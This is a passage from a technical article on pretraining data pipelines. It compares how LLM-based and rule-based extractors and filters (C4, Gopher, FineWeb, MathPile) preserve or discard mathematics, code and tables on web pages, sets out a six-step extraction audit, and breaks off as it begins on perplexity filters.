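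The team also tried larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, on a sample of 7 million documents. Models trained on the resulting texts performed similarly, so the smaller Phi-4 was good enough. But even Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, takes a lot of compute to run on web pages. The team ran it on 229.54 million pages, and running it on all 300 billion pages in Common Crawl would have taken about 1,300 times as much.

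### When the model changes the content

Phi-4 generates the full text of the cleaned page, so it can change anything on it, while MinerU-HTML's model can only choose which blocks to keep. NVIDIA also prompts Phi-4 to fix typos and grammar, rewrite unclear sentences while preserving their meaning, and make small changes to faulty code so that it runs.

In a second exercise on the textbook page, about water boiling in a pan, one step of the original solution refers to 1 g of water that "melts in one second". In the Nemotron-CC-Math version, the water "evaporates". Phi-4 corrected the textbook's error, but in doing so it changed the physics, not the formatting. Similar edits could introduce errors on pages where an unusual statement is correct.

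Phi-4 doesn't always follow the prompt, either. It has instructions to put formulas between single dollar signs, but both cleaned pages printed in the paper use other LaTeX delimiters. This is harmless by itself, but it means Phi-4 might also break other rules in the prompt, such as the one against removing mathematics.

MegaMath also has a rewritten subset, MegaMath-Web-Pro, and some of its problems are worse. Zhou and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to reorganise each page into a concise, "information-dense" version. The rewritten version of a blog post about multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros ends with a multiple-choice question and answer that aren't in the original. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also found documents that repeat the same few sentences for pages, including one where "the angle will be calculated and displayed" appears again and again. MegaMath's classifier gave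 another of these documents a mathematics score of 0.9997. They don't estimate how common such documents are.

The NVIDIA team measured such changes on 100 pages that appear in all four corpora they were comparing. They had GPT-5.1 compare each version with the Lynx text and score it from 0 to 3.

| Corpus | Mathematics | Code | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 2.55 | 3.00 | 2.44 |
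| FineMath | 2.31 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| OpenWebMath | 2.28 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 1.85 | 1.75 | – |

FineMath is another open corpus of mathematical web pages. Nemotron-CC-Math scored highest on mathematics and code but lower than both FineMath and OpenWebMath on faithfulness, which measures whether the main content is complete and keeps its meaning. The team attributes this to deliberate compression and rewriting of contextual details. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the judge was instructed to deduct points only for missing content, changed meaning or damage to the science, and not for paraphrasing.

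The differences in faithfulness could be partly noise, because they are small and the sample is only 100 pages. The judge also treated the Lynx text as the original, which favours Nemotron-CC-Math because the judge couldn't detect anything that Lynx had lost. Because every page had to be in all four corpora, the test leaves out pages that the older pipelines damaged so badly that their filters removed them.

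A team that adopts this approach should keep the Lynx text beside the rewritten version, so that software can check whether each number in the output also appears in the input and flag pages that have become much longer or shorter. These checks would catch many invented values and endless repetitions, but not a changed word, such as "evaporates" in place of "melts".

### Why the sizes don't measure recall

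The three corpora differ greatly in size:

| Corpus | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | How the team found pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 6.3 | 14.7 | Prefilter on Common Crawl |
| MegaMath-Web | 106.5 | 263.9 | Classifier on 99 crawls |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 101.2 | 133.3 | Addresses from earlier corpora |

The token counts in the table don't measure recall, the share of the web's mathematics that each pipeline saved, because they also depend on how much boilerplate remains and how strictly the team filtered for quality. Nemotron-CC-Math had 354.7 billion tokens before its quality filter and deduplication. The filter scored pages from 1 to 5 and removed those with a 1 or 2, which took out 204.7 billion tokens. MegaMath-Web didn't go through this filter, although its Pro subset did. Nemotron-CC-Math is therefore half the size of MegaMath-Web mostly because its developers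 were more selective.

None of the three teams can calculate recall, because they don't know how many mathematical pages there are. Mathematics is so rare in Common Crawl that a person who labelled 10,000 random pages would probably find fewer than 100 mathematical ones, too few to cover all the forms an equation can take. Zhou and colleagues tested their classifier on arXiv papers, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and textbooks, where changes to its training raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 81.8 to 98.8 percent. Mathematics is much easier to recognise in these sources than on an obscure course page with its formulas in images.

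Nemotron-CC-Math also can't recover pages that earlier projects all missed, because it didn't search Common Crawl for mathematics. It considered training a classifier to do this, but the classifier would have had to be simple enough to run on every page, and attempts to find more technical pages let in too many irrelevant ones. Instead, it collected the web addresses in OpenWebMath, MegaMath, FineMath and a fourth corpus, InfiMM-WebMath, and fetched the original HTML from 98 crawls. It can therefore repair a page on those lists that was extracted badly, as it did with the ice-box exercise.

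The four projects aren't independent, so combining their lists helps less than it might seem. The MegaMath team trained its first classifier to recognize mathematics using a million OpenWebMath pages. The team later retrained it on pages labelled by a language model, but those pages had already passed the first classifier. Both projects also kept only English pages. No list can include a page that the crawler never visited, and Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample that doesn't generally cover any website in full.

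The pages most likely to be missing are the ones the new method was designed to recover. If the earlier rules didn't recognise the form of a page's equations, the page was less likely to be identified as mathematical and added to a list. Pages that weren't listed were never passed to Lynx, which might have extracted their equations without difficulty.

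## Auditing extraction before any filter runs

An extraction audit compares a sample of raw pages with the text an extractor made from them. It should come before any filtering, because filters remove many of the pages that the extractor damaged most. Paster and colleagues noticed that some corpora look clean even though their developers used a poor extractor. The quality filters had rejected the badly extracted pages, including whole websites with good content. Someone who reads only the finished corpus therefore sees the pages that were extracted well.

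The audit has six steps. It needs raw HTML from WARC files and someone to read about 1,600 pages, but very little computing.

### Step 1: Draw two samples

An audit starts with a uniform sample of about 1,000 pages. The auditor picks WARC files at random from several crawls, old and new, because websites have changed how they display equations and code. The auditor then picks HTML pages at random within each file and saves the HTML with the page's record ID and capture date, which Li and colleagues used to match different extractions of the same page.

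Even if mathematics made up 1 percent of the crawl, this sample would contain only about ten mathematical pages. A second sample should therefore include about 200 pages each for mathematics, code and tables, chosen by signs of structured content in their HTML.

For mathematics, the strings in Paster and colleagues' prefilter are a good start. They include "mathjax", `<math`, `math-container`, `katex.min.css`, `latex.php`, "codecogs" and `tex.cgi`. For code, the tags to look for are `<pre>` and `<code>`.

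Tables are harder to select because many websites use `<table>` for page layout. Li and colleagues first kept tables with suitable numbers of rows and columns and a consistent row structure. These rules still let in clothing size charts, forum landing pages and empty calendars, so they trained a small classifier with such tables as bad examples and tables from sources such as English Wikipedia and government sites as good ones. An audit of 200 pages doesn't need a classifier, since a person can discard the size charts by hand. But it should select pages from the raw HTML, as Li and colleagues did, because a sample selected from extracted text would leave out any table that the extractor had dropped.

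The markers are imperfect. A website may load MathJax on every page, including pages without equations, and a page with its equations in plain Unicode may have no marker. Whoever reads the samples should note which marked pages have equations and look for unmarked pages with equations in the uniform sample.

### Step 2: Count what survives

The next step is to write a script that counts the equations, code lines and table cells in each page's HTML, then counts how many appear in the extracted text. Dividing the second count by the first gives the share preserved.

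The script has to check layout as well as characters. If an extractor merges two columns of the earlier nine-cell planet table and returns "Jupiter 5.2011.86", a simple search still finds the contents of all nine cells and gives a score of 100 percent. If the script counts a cell only when a space, a bar or a line break separates it from its neighbours, the score falls to three out of nine. Similarly, a code line should count only if it is on its own line with its original indentation. By that rule, the `orbit_years` function scores zero out of four if Trafilatura squeezes it onto one line.

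For equations, the script should ignore spaces and delimiters, since an extractor may harmlessly change the delimiters. It should also count each KaTeX formula once, even though the page may store it three times. Plain MathML has no LaTeX string to search for, so the script can only compare the number of equations in the HTML with the number in the extracted text.

An audit should report the share of pages that lost everything as well as the overall share preserved. If one page keeps all 900 of its equations and nine other pages each lose all ten of theirs, the overall share preserved is 91 percent, but nine pages in ten have no equations left.

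OpenWebMath has similar counts for all 6.3 million of its documents. Paster and colleagues stored them in a metadata field, which the dataset card describes as JSON with information from the extraction process. One entry records whether the code found any mathematics on the page, and others count the equations in each form, under names such as `mathml`, `math_annotations` and `mathjax_inline_tex`. A user can, for example, select every page whose equations came from MathML and check whether the conversion worked.

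These counts cover only the equations that the code found. To calculate the share of equations preserved, a user would also have to count those in the original HTML. Paster and colleagues have published the extraction code, so a user can rerun it on the raw pages. The best place to start may be the 8.58 percent of documents, about 540,000 pages, in which the code found no mathematics. Those pages are in the corpus because their vocabulary looked mathematical. Some probably have no equations, but others may have equations in a form that the code missed.

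### Step 3: Run a second extractor

The script can count only the kinds of content it was written to recognise. Running a second extractor on the same pages can reveal other losses, such as a missing paragraph.

Ma and colleagues compared the texts that MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura extracted from each page by dividing the difference in their lengths by the length of the longer one. The result is 0 when the texts are equally long and close to 1 or −1 when one of them is almost empty. For example, if one extractor returns 5,000 characters and the other returns 500, the result has a magnitude of 0.9. On 800,000 pages, MinerU-HTML's text was on average 1.16 times as long as Trafilatura's.

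An audit should start with the pages at both ends of the range, but it should also include a few from the middle, where the two lengths are nearly equal. The team found faults there too. Trafilatura had mishandled a list on one page and dropped the title and author from another.

It is worth checking the HTML before counting an empty output as a failure. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), a benchmark of 2,008 recent web pages, flags 23 pages that show no content until a script runs. An extractor that works from static HTML should return nothing for those pages.

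The second extractor should work differently from the first, or both may fail on the same pages. Trafilatura sometimes falls back on jusText, so those two are a poor pair. Comparing OpenWebMath's text with MegaMath's wouldn't have shown that the ice-box exercise was missing its temperatures, because both had lost them. Lynx, the text browser Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used, kept them and is a good second extractor for technical pages. Its text will usually be longer because it includes menus, so the counts from step 2 are a better comparison than total lengths.

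Sorting the disagreements by website also helps, because one mishandled template can cause many of them. In Li and colleagues' comparison of three extractors, a single extractor supplied at least four fifths of the surviving pages for 7.6 percent of websites with at least 50 such pages.

### Step 4: Read the pages and label the faults

Open each saved page in a browser, put the extracted text beside it, and label every fault. Four labels are enough for most pages:

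| Label | Meaning | Example from an article on orbits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Content is absent | The planet table is gone |
| Corrupted | Characters are wrong or out of order | A fraction comes out upside down |
| Flattened | Characters are right, but the layout is lost | T² becomes T2 |
| Boilerplate kept | Text comes from outside the main content | "Main menu" precedes the first paragraph |

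The labels matter because different faults need different repairs. A missing table usually means the extractor classified it as boilerplate, so the team needs different settings or another extractor. Flattened code may need only a setting that preserves line breaks. Leftover menus are often the least urgent fault, since later steps can delete them.

Two people should independently label some of the same pages so the team can check how well they agree. Essential AI had six people label documents by subject, type, reasoning depth and education level, and their agreement was modest. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that pairs scored between 0.38 and 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Extraction faults may be easier to agree on.

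Essential-Web labels extraction problems in two categories, extraction artifacts and missing content. The artifact labels are leftover HTML, text extraction errors (broken formulas, encoding errors and badly parsed tables), irrelevant content, and none. The missing-content labels cover cut-off text, "click here" references, incoherent flow, missing images, and missing data, such as a mention of "Table 3" with no table. A document can have up to two labels in each category. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) keeps both categories in an extended version of the labelling scheme.

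A language model with half a billion parameters assigned these labels from the extracted text, without access to the original page, so it couldn't detect when an extractor had removed a table that no sentence mentions.

The labels are also unreliable. Essential AI compared them with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents. For extraction artifacts, the small model's labels matched those of the larger models 79 percent of the time, but chance would produce 71 percent agreement because a few labels account for most documents. Kappa, the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, is therefore (0.79 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.28 (the paper gives 0.27, presumably from unrounded figures). For missing content, kappa was 0.48. The small model's 32-billion-parameter teacher model scored 0.74 for extraction artifacts and 0.66 for missing content.

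An auditor can still use Essential-Web to find examples of damaged pages, but shouldn't use its labels to estimate how common the damage is.

### Step 5: Work out the failure rates

Suppose a reader checks 200 mathematical pages and finds that 30 of them, or 15 percent, have lost all their equations. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, so the true rate is probably between 10 and 20 percent. That is precise enough to show that the extractor has a serious problem. Halving the margin would take four times as many pages.

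If none of the 200 pages fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, about one in twenty samples of that size would have no failures.

This calculation assumes that pages fail independently, but pages from one website tend to fail together. Stack Exchange sites supply 18 percent of the documents in OpenWebMath. A sample of 200 pages with the same make-up would include about 36 of them, and if the extractor mishandled their template, they would add 18 percentage points to the failure rate. Resampling whole websites gives a safer margin. Each round draws websites at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many websites as the sample contains, and then calculates the failure rate for their pages. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the range. Foley used the same method with individual pages and got margins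 of 0.01 on a score for 793 articles and 0.06 for 113 forum pages.

To estimate the rate for the whole crawl, weight each group by its share of pages. Suppose 1 percent of pages are mathematical and 40 percent of those fail, while 2 percent of all other pages fail. The overall rate is:

```
0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0238
```

The overall rate of ruined pages is 2.4 percent, which looks harmless even though two in five mathematical pages are ruined. If the team repaired all of those mathematical pages, the overall rate would fall only to 2.0 percent. A uniform sample of 1,000 pages has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points at these rates, so it probably wouldn't show the difference. The audit should always report the rate for each group beside the overall rate.

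The team can get the weights from a quick search for the step 1 markers in a larger random set of WARC files. The 1 percent is then the share of pages with mathematical markers, and pages with unmarked mathematics count among the other pages. Some pages have both equations and tables, so the team should assign each page to one group by a fixed rule to avoid counting it twice.

### Step 6: Keep the faults as tests

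Auditors should save the HTML of each faulty page, along with a few automatic checks on its text. A web address alone isn't enough, because the page may change.

Foley's benchmark has a simple format for auditing extraction. Each page comes with short phrases of three to eight words that a correct extraction must include, and boilerplate phrases that it must leave out. Resiliparse returned 74.5 percent of the required phrases and 22.8 percent of the forbidden ones, while Trafilatura returned 69.5 percent and 6.6 percent.

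Searching for phrases doesn't test layout, so technical pages need stricter checks. For the article on orbits, one check could require the exact string `T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}`. Another could pass the extracted function to Python and see whether it parses. A third could require "Jupiter", "5.20" and "11.86" to be separate items on the same line.

The checks should run whenever the extractor's version or settings change. They should include some pages that the old version handled well, because a new rule can fix extraction on one website and break it on another.

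It also helps to rerun the original random sample and compare the results page by page. Suppose the old version fails on 30 of the 200 mathematical pages and the new one fails on 18. Because the pages are the same, the team can count how many changed. If the new version repaired 14 pages and broke 2, two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 240 comparisons. Results from two separate samples would be much weaker evidence, because the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of more than 6 points and could easily be chance.

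After the team has tuned the extractor on these pages, the failure rate measured on them will understate the rate on other pages, so the team needs a new sample to estimate it again.

### Scores against human extraction

A benchmark can replace some of the reading by comparing an extractor's output with text that people selected by hand. The largest one for current extractors is WebMainBench, which Ma and colleagues built to test MinerU-HTML. It has 7,887 pages, 90 percent of them drawn at random from Common Crawl and the rest from high-traffic websites. Annotators marked the main content of each page. They included user comments and the reference lists of academic papers, and left out advertisements, view counts and links to related articles.

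The overall score is ROUGE-N F1 with N = 5, which compares runs of five consecutive words (strictly, tokens). Precision is the share of the extractor's runs that are also in the human version. Recall is the share of the human version's runs that the extractor returned. F1 combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the human version has 1,000 words, which make 996 five-word runs. An extractor returns the first 600 words correctly, followed by 200 words of menu. Its output has 796 runs, and 596 of them match. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

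F1 detects lost paragraphs well but can miss a lost number. If an extractor drops one word from the middle of the same page, F1 is still 0.995, even if that word is the temperature a reader needs to solve the exercise.

Ma and colleagues therefore scored structured content separately, on 545 pages that are rich in it. For code and formulas they used edit similarity. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and edit similarity is:

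```
1 − edit distance / length of the longer string
```

Kepler's law in LaTeX has 27 characters. If an extractor returns `T2=4π2a3GM` instead, the edit distance is 18 and the similarity is 0.33. If it returns the LaTeX with T³ in place of T², the similarity is 0.96, even though the law is wrong. For tables, the team used a similar measure that compares the structure of rows and cells.

| Measure | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
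|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, ROUGE-N F1 | 0.818 | 0.636 | 0.623 |
| Code, edit similarity | 0.909 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Formulas, edit similarity | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.678 |
| Tables, structural similarity | 0.739 | 0.341 | 0.023 |

The extracted code is probably better than its scores suggest. The `orbit_years` function squeezed onto one line still has an edit similarity of 0.84 to the original, so lost indentation can't explain an average of 0.13. Ma and colleagues note that Resiliparse often leaves out the Markdown markers around code blocks. The most likely explanation for the very low scores is that the scoring software uses those markers to find code and gives almost no credit to code without them. MinerU-HTML writes Markdown, so its score reflects its output format as well as its accuracy.

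MinerU-HTML's lead over Trafilatura is also much smaller on benchmarks from other teams. On a collection of older datasets, Ma and colleagues report 0.800 for MinerU-HTML and 0.783 for Trafilatura. Foley measured 0.827 for MinerU-HTML and 0.791 for Trafilatura. In Foley's results, MinerU-HTML was far ahead on forums (0.794 to 0.575), while Trafilatura was ahead on software documentation (0.888 to 0.838).

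Foley's results also have weaknesses. The scoring counts matching words in any order, so an extractor loses no points for flattening a table. A language model drafted the reference texts, and one person did the final review. Foley also develops a competing extractor, which scored highest at 0.859. Together, the benchmarks are good evidence that MinerU-HTML selects the main content better than Trafilatura, but an 18-point lead probably overstates the difference.

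Even a fair score of this kind may not predict which text is better for training. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which Trafilatura matched human extraction much better than jusText did, but Nemotron-CC trained models on text from each and got similar results. Trafilatura's score for table structure on WebMainBench is fifteen times Resiliparse's, yet Li and colleagues found that a model trained on Resiliparse text did far better on questions about tables than one trained on Trafilatura text. The two studies used different pages, but Resiliparse's plain columns were evidently good enough for the model to learn from.

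The mismatch has at least two causes. Filters later in the pipeline remove some of the boilerplate that lowers an extractor's benchmark score. F1 also penalizes a leftover menu about as much as a lost paragraph of the same length, even though a model can still learn from a paragraph with a menu beside it. A team can use these scores to find the kinds of page on which its extractor fails, but it should train small models on each extractor's output before choosing one.

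## Rule-based filters and why technical pages fail them

Even when extraction preserves a page's equations, they can cause a rule-based filter to reject the page, because the filter's thresholds are designed for ordinary prose. These thresholds usually exclude spam and leftover menus, but also many proofs, code listings and tables. Most open corpora borrow their rules from C4, MassiveWeb or FineWeb, often in combination.

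### C4: curly brackets and full stops

Google researchers built C4 in 2019 to train T5, a model they tested on tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering. They expected source code to be of little use for these tasks. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), they tried to remove it by dropping every page that contained the curly bracket `{`, which is common in programming languages but not in natural text.

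LaTeX also uses curly brackets, to group symbols. Kepler's third law, `T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}`, has two pairs, so the rule would remove an entire 3,000-word article on orbits if it included this one equation. The paper gives code as the only reason for the rule, so the loss of mathematics was probably an accident.

C4 also deletes individual lines, keeping only those that have at least three words and end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. The four lines of the `orbit_years` function end in colons, a round bracket and a digit, so C4 would delete all four. The rest of the page could stay because the function has no curly brackets, but the text would then explain code that is no longer there. The same rule removes table rows and displayed equations.

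Another rule deletes any line with the word "Javascript", because many pages include a warning to turn it on. In a JavaScript tutorial, this removes the lines that name the subject. C4 also drops pages with fewer than five sentences, which can remove a page that states a formula and defines its symbols.

### The Gopher rules

DeepMind applied its MassiveWeb rules to whole documents and removed any document that failed even one. The thresholds in this table come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The last column gives examples of technical content that can fail these rules.

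| Measure | Page fails if | Technical content at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Under 50 or over 100,000 words | Short formula pages, long manuals |
| Mean word length | Under 3 or over 10 characters | Single-letter variables, long strings of data |
| Hash signs or ellipses | More than 0.1 per word, for either | Python comments, number sequences |
| Words with at least one letter | Under 80% | Operators and numbers |
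| Stop words | Fewer than two from a list of eight | Code listings, data tables |
| Lines that start with a bullet | Over 90% | Lists of commands or settings |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | Over 30% | Shortened listings |

The eight stop words are "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Almost any page with a few English sentences contains at least two of them, so this rule mainly affects pages that are all code or all data.

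The rule about letters can remove pages that contain a lot of prose. Suppose an article has 300 words of text and a table of the distances and periods of 20 planets and moons. If the extractor returns the table in plain columns, 40 of the page's 365 words (11 percent) contain no letters, and the page passes. If the extractor writes the table in Markdown and the filter splits words at spaces, every vertical bar counts as a word. Then 125 of 450 words (28 percent) contain no letters, and the filter removes the whole article.

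DeepMind added a second group of rules against repetition. A page fails if more than 30 percent of its lines or paragraphs are duplicates, or if duplicate lines or paragraphs contain more than 20 percent of its characters. It also fails if its most common two-word phrase accounts for more than 20 percent of the characters, a limit that falls to 16 percent for four-word phrases. For longer phrases, the limit applies to all repeated phrases of a given length combined, and is 15 percent for five-word phrases and 10 percent for ten-word ones.

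Mathematical writing repeats itself because precise statements need fixed wording. The phrase "for every ε > 0 there exists δ > 0 such that" has 12 words and 33 characters, not counting spaces. If it appears four times in a proof of 800 characters, the last three uses make up 12 percent of the text, which is over the limit for repeated ten-word sequences. Code repeats whole lines, such as the closing curly bracket that often has a line to itself in many languages. If a 20-line listing has eight such lines and the filter ignores indentation, seven of them are duplicates, or 35 percent of the listing's lines.

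Some of these rules affect few ordinary pages. *AboutMe* (2024) applied them to pages on which people and organisations describe themselves. The length rule affected 20.1 percent of pages, the repetition rules 13.4 percent and the stop-word rule 9.7 percent. The rule on the share of words that contain letters affected only 3.5 percent, and none of the others affected more than 1.1 percent. A developer who checked the rules on pages like these would have little reason to worry about the letter rule.

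DeepMind didn't release its filtering software, so other teams wrote their own versions, which don't always match the Gopher paper. *AboutMe* started from Dolma's version, which measured the median word length, and had to change it back to the mean. Two teams that both report using the Gopher rules may therefore have removed different pages.

### FineWeb's additions

FineWeb applies the Gopher rules at their original thresholds, followed by most of C4's. Penedo and colleagues tested the C4 rules on a 2019 crawl. The punctuation rule improved the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30 percent of all tokens. The team considered this too much and left the rule out.

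FineWeb kept the curly-bracket rule, which removes any page containing a curly bracket. In the crawl tested, it removed 2.8 percent of tokens and gave a small improvement. FineWeb had about 20 trillion tokens at that stage, so if the share was similar in the other crawls, the rule removed more than 500 billion. Much of that was probably stray JavaScript, but the rule also removes mathematical pages with intact LaTeX. If the extractor deletes a page's equations, the page has no curly brackets left and can pass.

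To find new rules, the team measured over 50 properties of two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which their deduplication experiments had shown to be better. They looked for values that were more common in the worse version, which gave 16 candidate rules, and trained a model on the output of each. The three best went into FineWeb:

| A page fails if | Tokens removed (%) |
|---|---|
| At most 0.12 of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14 |
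| At least 0.1 of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47 |
| At least 0.67 of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.73 |

The first rule is a milder form of C4's punctuation rule, but it removes whole pages. Take a programming tutorial with 50 lines, of which 45 are code and five are paragraphs that end in a full stop. The share of lines ending in punctuation is 5/50, or 0.10, so the rule removes the page. With a sixth paragraph the share would be 6/51, or just under 0.12, which still fails. The page needs seven paragraphs to pass, however long they are. C4's line rule would have deleted the code but kept the five paragraphs, while FineWeb's rule removes both.

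The tutorial might also fail the third rule. Code lines are often short, and three of the four lines in `orbit_years` have fewer than 30 characters, counting indentation. If 34 of the tutorial's 50 lines are that short, the share is 0.68.

Penedo and colleagues' method was more systematic than choosing thresholds by reading samples, but it couldn't protect technical pages. It compared two versions of the crawl that differed mainly in how much advertising and spam they contained. In that comparison, a low share of punctuated lines is a good sign of spam, and the few pages of code or equations would barely have affected the result.

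### MathPile's own rules

Researchers working on mathematics noticed the problem early. *MATHPILE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of 9.5 billion tokens, mostly from arXiv papers. The researchers decided that existing filters could exclude valuable documents if applied unchanged, so they wrote 11 rules of their own.

MathPile's biggest change to the Gopher rules was to reject a page only if more than 80 percent of its words have no letter, up from 20 percent. It also raised the limit on ellipses from 0.1 to 0.5 per word. MathPile deletes a line that mentions JavaScript only if the line is under 200 characters and also mentions "enable", "disable" or "browser", so it keeps most sentences in a JavaScript tutorial. It has no rule against curly brackets or unpunctuated lines, but it keeps some of the Gopher rules, including the limits on mean word length and bullet points.

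The new rules removed only about 1,100 documents and 17 million tokens, or roughly 0.2 percent of the corpus. This is weak evidence that the rules would work on the open web, because papers, textbooks and Wikipedia articles contain little spam, and the corpus's web pages came from SlimPajama, which other teams had already filtered.

Wang and colleagues searched two parts of SlimPajama for documents with a double dollar sign and at least one of 11 common LaTeX commands. They found 72,137 in the part made from Common Crawl with other filters, and 4,307 in the part made from C4. The two parts differ in size, but C4's rule against curly brackets is probably the main reason for such a large gap.

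The team also found that their language classifier scored some English mathematical documents below 0.5 because of all the symbols, so they lowered the threshold to 0.3 for arXiv papers and 0.1 for Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. FineWeb's threshold is 0.65. C4 used a different language detector and required a probability of at least 0.99.

### Testing the Gopher rules on curated technical pages

MathPile acted on a risk it hadn't measured. The largest measurement so far is in *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), which describes an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in November. Reflection sorted its web pages by subject and filtered each group separately. It then ran the standard Gopher rules over the finished mathematics, code and STEM (science and engineering) data to test what they would remove. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each group. This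 adds up to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 percent of the 13.73 trillion unique tokens in Beam's training mixture.

Unsorted English web text seems to survive filtering better than this. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several filters to a random sample of Common Crawl text. An English filter kept 28.2 percent of the tokens, and the RefinedWeb rules, which include an English filter and several of the Gopher rules, kept 13 percent. About 46 percent of the English text therefore survived the remaining rules, compared with 12 to 20 percent of Reflection's technical text under the Gopher rules alone. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different crawls and extractors, but a quality filter should at least keep a larger share of curated pages than of random ones.

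Reflection's result measures how strongly two sets of filters disagree, but it doesn't prove that the 1.8 trillion tokens were good, because the company's own pipeline decided which pages to keep. Reflection used classifiers to find pages with substantial technical content, which are also the pages most likely to have many symbols and few sentences. It then used quality scores from a language model to help choose its rules. The report doesn't compare a model trained with these tokens to one trained without them. Some of the tokens may come from repetitive or badly formatted text that the Gopher rules would have correctly removed.

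The report also doesn't break the losses down by rule, so other developers can't use it to decide which threshold to change. Since the figures count tokens, a small number of very long documents could have a large effect. The total is also hard to reconcile with another table, which gives 3.05 trillion tokens for the three groups after filtering. Removing 80 percent of that would mean losing 2.4 trillion. The final mixture presumably included only part of this data.

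Even if half of the 1.8 trillion tokens were worthless, Beam would have lost 900 billion tokens of useful technical text to the Gopher rules. That is more than three times the size of MegaMath-Web.

Meituan's *CuraWeb* also reports that the traditional rules systematically removed pages with formulas and LaTeX. Those rules kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents. Meituan dropped five rules and loosened three more, lowering the threshold for letters from 0.8 to 0.26, and kept 34.2 billion. The paper treats this difference as proof that the old rules removed too much useful text, but keeping more pages doesn't show that the added ones are useful. The next step gives better evidence. A model scored the documents for writing quality, coherence, completeness and safety, and 23.2 billion passed. The old rules would have removed at least 10.5 billion of those.

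Not all of those pages were technical, and the old rules in this test may have been harsher than DeepMind's. *CuraWeb* describes the 0.8 threshold as a share of characters, but DeepMind applied it to words. In ordinary English, spaces and punctuation are about a fifth of the characters, so a page of plain prose could fail the character version. The paper also lists the original text-length limit as 10,000, but DeepMind allowed 100,000 words.

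### Why developers still use the rules

The rules only require counting, so they take little compute and run on ordinary processors. They are also much easier to inspect than a trained classifier, because anyone can work out which threshold a page crossed. DeepMind considered ranking documents by the probability a language model assigned them, but decided against it. The method took a lot of compute and could introduce bias, and repetitive text can score well on it. The rules against repetition were also meant to reduce repetition in model output. Language models of the time tended to repeat themselves, and DeepMind suspected that repetitive training text was partly responsible.

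Rule-based filters also improve average results. DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on text from each stage of its pipeline and found that the simple filters greatly reduced prediction errors on its three test sets, including book passages and a summarisation dataset. Penedo and colleagues found that the Gopher rules, combined with a URL blocklist and an English filter, clearly raised benchmark scores. Their own three rules raised scores by about 1 percent while removing 22 percent of the tokens. Gowtham and colleagues saw a similar benefit from standard document filters in FLUX.

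The Gopher rules don't remove all scientific writing. A paper or article written mostly in full sentences can pass every rule. Four of the six websites that supplied the most tokens to MassiveWeb were academic or scientific, although DeepMind hadn't tried to favour them.

A rule can raise the average score and still be bad for technical pages. *Dolma* (2024) describes a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model in which C4's punctuation rule, used alone, beat both the full set of C4 rules and the full set of Gopher rules. It was also the strongest single C4 rule in FineWeb's test. Yet this rule deletes nearly every equation, table row and line of code. FineWeb's benchmarks barely test such content, so their scores reflect the benefit of cleaner prose but hardly any of the harm from losing technical material.

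The share of pages these rules remove also depends on the starting collection, so a team can't assume that thresholds from another corpus will have the same effect on its own. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that the MassiveWeb rules removed about 20 percent of documents from its collection, and C4's page-level rules about 43 percent.

With enough computing power, filtering may stop being useful. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens and on filtered versions of it, making many passes over the same text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text. The version filtered only for repetition was not the best choice at any level of compute.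 The team measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus. C4 and FineWeb-Edu had already been filtered with the curly-bracket rule, so the tests barely measured performance on LaTeX or code and, if anything, should have favoured filtered training data.

These experiments were small. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full pool of 240 trillion unfiltered tokens could become better than filtering at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is around 300,000 times the compute used to pretrain Beam, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. At current compute budgets, general web text still needs filtering, and the easiest improvement is to stop applying thresholds designed for prose to pages of mathematics and code.

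## Perplexity filters and unfamiliar notation

A language model trained mostly on prose predicts equations badly, so a perplexity filter can reject many of the same technical pages as a rule-based filter, even though it has no rule about symbols or line endings.

### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a document of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the formula is:

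```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ ... xᵢ₋₁) )
```

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/200, the perplexity is 200. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

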